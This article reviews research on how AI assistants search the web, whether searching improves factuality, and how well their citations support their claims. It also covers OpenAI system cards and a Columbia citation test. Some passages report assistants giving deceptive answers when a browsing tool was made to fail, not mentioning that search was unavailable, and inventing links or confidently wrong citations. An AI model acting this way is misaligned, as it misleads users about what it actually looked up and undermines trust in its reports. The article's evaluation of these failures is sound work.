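| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

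With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched the web in response to 478 messages instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat. Even the line about over-browsing raised GPT-5.3-chat's count only to 169. The differences between models therefore come mostly from what the models know or how OpenAI trained them. The instructions could have a somewhat larger effect than it appears, because the researchers supplied them as a separate developer message and parts of a model's original instructions may still have applied.

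All three models come from OpenAI, so the experiment can't explain why Claude searched about six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Claude's training, its instructions and the software around it could all have contributed.

The researchers also reached the models through an API, the interface companies provide for other software, where a model may behave differently than in the company's own app. Of the 500 messages that had originally led ChatGPT to search, at least 360 did not lead GPT-5.3-chat to search, though many of the original replies probably came from other models. Grok cited an average of 0.7 links per reply in the donated conversations and 5.7 through the API. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for OpenAI, whose API cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same exact pages.

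### Did the searches help?

Amani and colleagues switched search off and reran the messages that had led each model to search. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the factuality of all the replies from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table combine the published scores into an average over all 1,000 messages.

| Model | Searched messages, search on | Searched messages, search off | Messages it didn't search for | All messages, search on | All messages, search off |
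|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 | 3.90 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 | 3.43 | 3.06 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 | 3.95 | 3.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 | 3.48 | 3.58 |

Searching raised the factuality scores of three models and slightly lowered Claude's. With search, Claude's replies became more complete (from 3.30 to 3.47) but less relevant (from 3.85 to 3.72). GPT-5.3-chat improved most in completeness, from 2.56 to 3.52.

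Over all 1,000 messages, GPT-5.3-chat and Grok ended up with nearly the same factuality score, although Grok sent 2,885 queries and GPT-5.3-chat only 279. GPT-5.3-chat scored higher from memory, so it had less to gain from searching. Claude sent 2,000 queries and scored slightly lower. If these scores are right, many of Claude's searches weren't worth making.

However, the scores may be biased against searching. The judge's prompt contained the user's message and the reply but none of the sources, so the judge apparently had to rely on what it learned in training. If a search found something that happened after that training, an accurate reply could look false. The real gains from searching may therefore be larger, and Claude's loss of 0.12 points may not be real.

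There is also little evidence that the judge's scores match human judgement. Three of the researchers scored 30 replies, and the judge came within one point of their median 67% of the time for factuality, 73% for completeness and 77% for relevance. Two random scores on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The researchers hardly agreed with each other about factuality, with a weighted kappa of 0.005, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thirty replies with so little agreement can't confirm that the judge was right, although kappa can be misleadingly low when most scores are similar. The paper's significance tests allow for random errors but can't detect a consistent bias in the judge.

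All four models scored higher on the messages they didn't search for, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when their memory is enough. But those messages may have been easier. For creative requests, the judge's instructions define factuality as internal consistency, so a story can get full marks. The researchers would have had to force a search on the same messages and compare the replies to find out whether skipping the search was right. Claude searched for at least 685 of the 860 messages that GPT-5.3-chat answered directly, so at least one of the two models made the wrong choice on those messages, unless Claude needed searches that GPT-5.3-chat didn't.

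### Queries and search results

The table shows averages from the donated conversations, for replies that involved a search.

| Platform | Queries per message | Results per query | Results per message | Links cited per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude | 1.80 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 3.5 |
| Grok | 4.55 | 9.0 | 40.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 4.9 |

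Claude sent one query at a time, while the other three often sent several at once. Parallel queries save time, but none can be based on the results of the others. Through the API, only GPT-5.3-chat sent parallel queries, so this behavior seems to depend on the surrounding software as well as the model.

The assistants shortened users' messages into search queries. Nearly 80% of the messages had more than 20 words, while almost all queries had fewer than 15. The queries were still much longer than the two to four words people usually type into a search engine. Most new words in a first query came from the conversation so far, which is necessary when the latest message depends on earlier ones. Later queries tended to add dates, places and names.

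Amani and colleagues write that queries increasingly draw on earlier search results, but their figures for each platform show this mainly for Grok. On ChatGPT and Claude, most of the new words in even the later queries came from the conversation, and few came from the results. An assistant can still respond to results without reusing their words, for example by dropping a line of inquiry that turned up nothing.

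The search engines behind the assistants also tend to return different websites, which matters because even a model that has learned to weigh evidence well can choose only from the results it gets. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but didn't appear in Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, was prominent only in DeepSeek's. Some of this reflects what each platform's users ask about, but large differences remained when all the models received the same messages.

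In these results, the assistants tended to cite pages on sites that place higher in the Tranco ranking. The paper calls these sites more authoritative, but Tranco measures popularity. A popular site can be unreliable, and a specialist source may rank low.

### What the citations cover

To check the citations, Amani and colleagues split each reply into single claims and had language models compare them with the text of the web pages. The models looked for support in this order:

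1. The citation directly after the claim supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the system.
2. Other pages cited in the same reply supported some of the rest.
3. Pages that the search had returned but the reply didn't cite supported another 14% to 53%.
4. No page supported the remaining claims, which made up at least 15% to 20% of the total.

In at least one system, pages the assistant retrieved but did not cite supported more of its claims than the citations attached to those claims did. When only an uncited page supports a claim, a user who wants to verify it has to search again for evidence the assistant had already found.

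The researchers say these claims rely on uncited results, but the model may have already known some of the facts. A claim with no matching page may come from the model's memory, but the model may also have inferred it from several pages or taken it from a page that has changed since the conversation.

The researchers also scored the factuality of individual claims, this time with a judge that could search the web.

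| Platform | Supported by the nearest citation | Supported only by an uncited result | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Claims without support scored lowest on every platform, although Claude's 3.31 is too uncertain to show a difference (95% interval 2.51 to 4.20). Part of the gap may come from the method. If a claim is true but very few pages mention it, the first check will find no support, and the judge's own search may find none either. Even so, the difference is large for ChatGPT and Grok, which gives users a reason to be more careful with statements that have no source.

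Most of the links worked. On ChatGPT, 86% of the cited pages that came from search results were reachable, the check was inconclusive for 10%, and 1.6% had disappeared but survived in the Internet Archive. The researchers classed the other 2.0% as hallucinated because the pages were missing and the archive had no copy. That label is doubtful because a page returned by a search engine probably existed and was later deleted. An assistant that searches therefore seems to have little trouble citing real pages, but more trouble matching them to its claims.

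### OpenAI's measurements

Developers also test how often their models make factual errors, sometimes with browsing both on and off. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, had error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% on three public tests with browsing off. With browsing on, the rates fell to 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, and the largest drop was on the test where the model had made the most errors from memory.

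On messages from ChatGPT users, again with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, several times the rate on the public tests. The rate for gpt-5-main, the faster model in the same series, was 9.6%. Comparisons between models can be misleading if their browsing settings differ. OpenAI compared its ChatGPT agent, which can always browse, with a browsing version of o3, and noted that o3 did better than in an earlier report that had tested it without browsing.

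OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes what appears to be the model that Amani and colleagues tested as GPT-5.3-chat. The company reports the following reductions in factual errors compared with earlier models:

| Test | With web search | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law and finance | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations that users had flagged for errors | 22.5% | 9.6% |

The larger reductions with web search suggest that the model got better at using evidence as well as at answering from memory. But these are relative changes, so they don't show how many errors remain.

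OpenAI also describes the model as less likely to "overindex on web results", which had led to long lists of links and loosely connected facts. In one example, a user asks about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. The older GPT-5.2 Instant names Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, from the offseason before, while GPT-5.3 Instant names Kyle Tucker's with the Los Angeles Dodgers. OpenAI presents this as better use of the web, but the example doesn't show whether the older model searched, so the mistake may have come from not searching rather than from using results poorly.

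OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. OpenAI also tested the model on questions that require browsing, but made every call to the browsing tool fail. The model was deceptive in 9.1% of these cases, about the same as its predecessor (9.4%). Deceptive replies are particularly misleading here because the user may think the assistant has just looked the answer up.

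OpenAI has replaced its everyday ChatGPT model more than once since Amani and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports significantly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant made. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cut the error rate by about a further 60% on each of three sets of difficult messages. In both cases, a language model with web access graded the answers. OpenAI chose the messages because they tend to cause errors, and warns that the rates don't represent ordinary use. The 60% figure also combines answers that used the web with answers that didn't, so the reduction can't be credited to better searching.

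OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another drop in errors on conversations that users had flagged. It also describes a test in which the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention that the tool was unavailable. Outsiders can't easily check such results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told *Fortune* (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

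### Tracing a quotation to its source

In early 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University independently tested the citations of eight AI search tools. It took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

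According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, AI search tools were generally bad at declining to answer when they couldn't identify an article, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Some invented links, and some cited copies on other sites instead of the original. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citations. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones.

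This task is harder than ordinary citation because the tool has to find one particular article, while an assistant answering a question can cite any suitable page it has already retrieved. Some of the publishers also blocked AI companies' crawlers, so a tool that respected the block might have had no way to find the article, though it could still have declined to answer. The results describe the products of early 2025, including Grok-2 and an early version of Grok-3, which are now several generations old.
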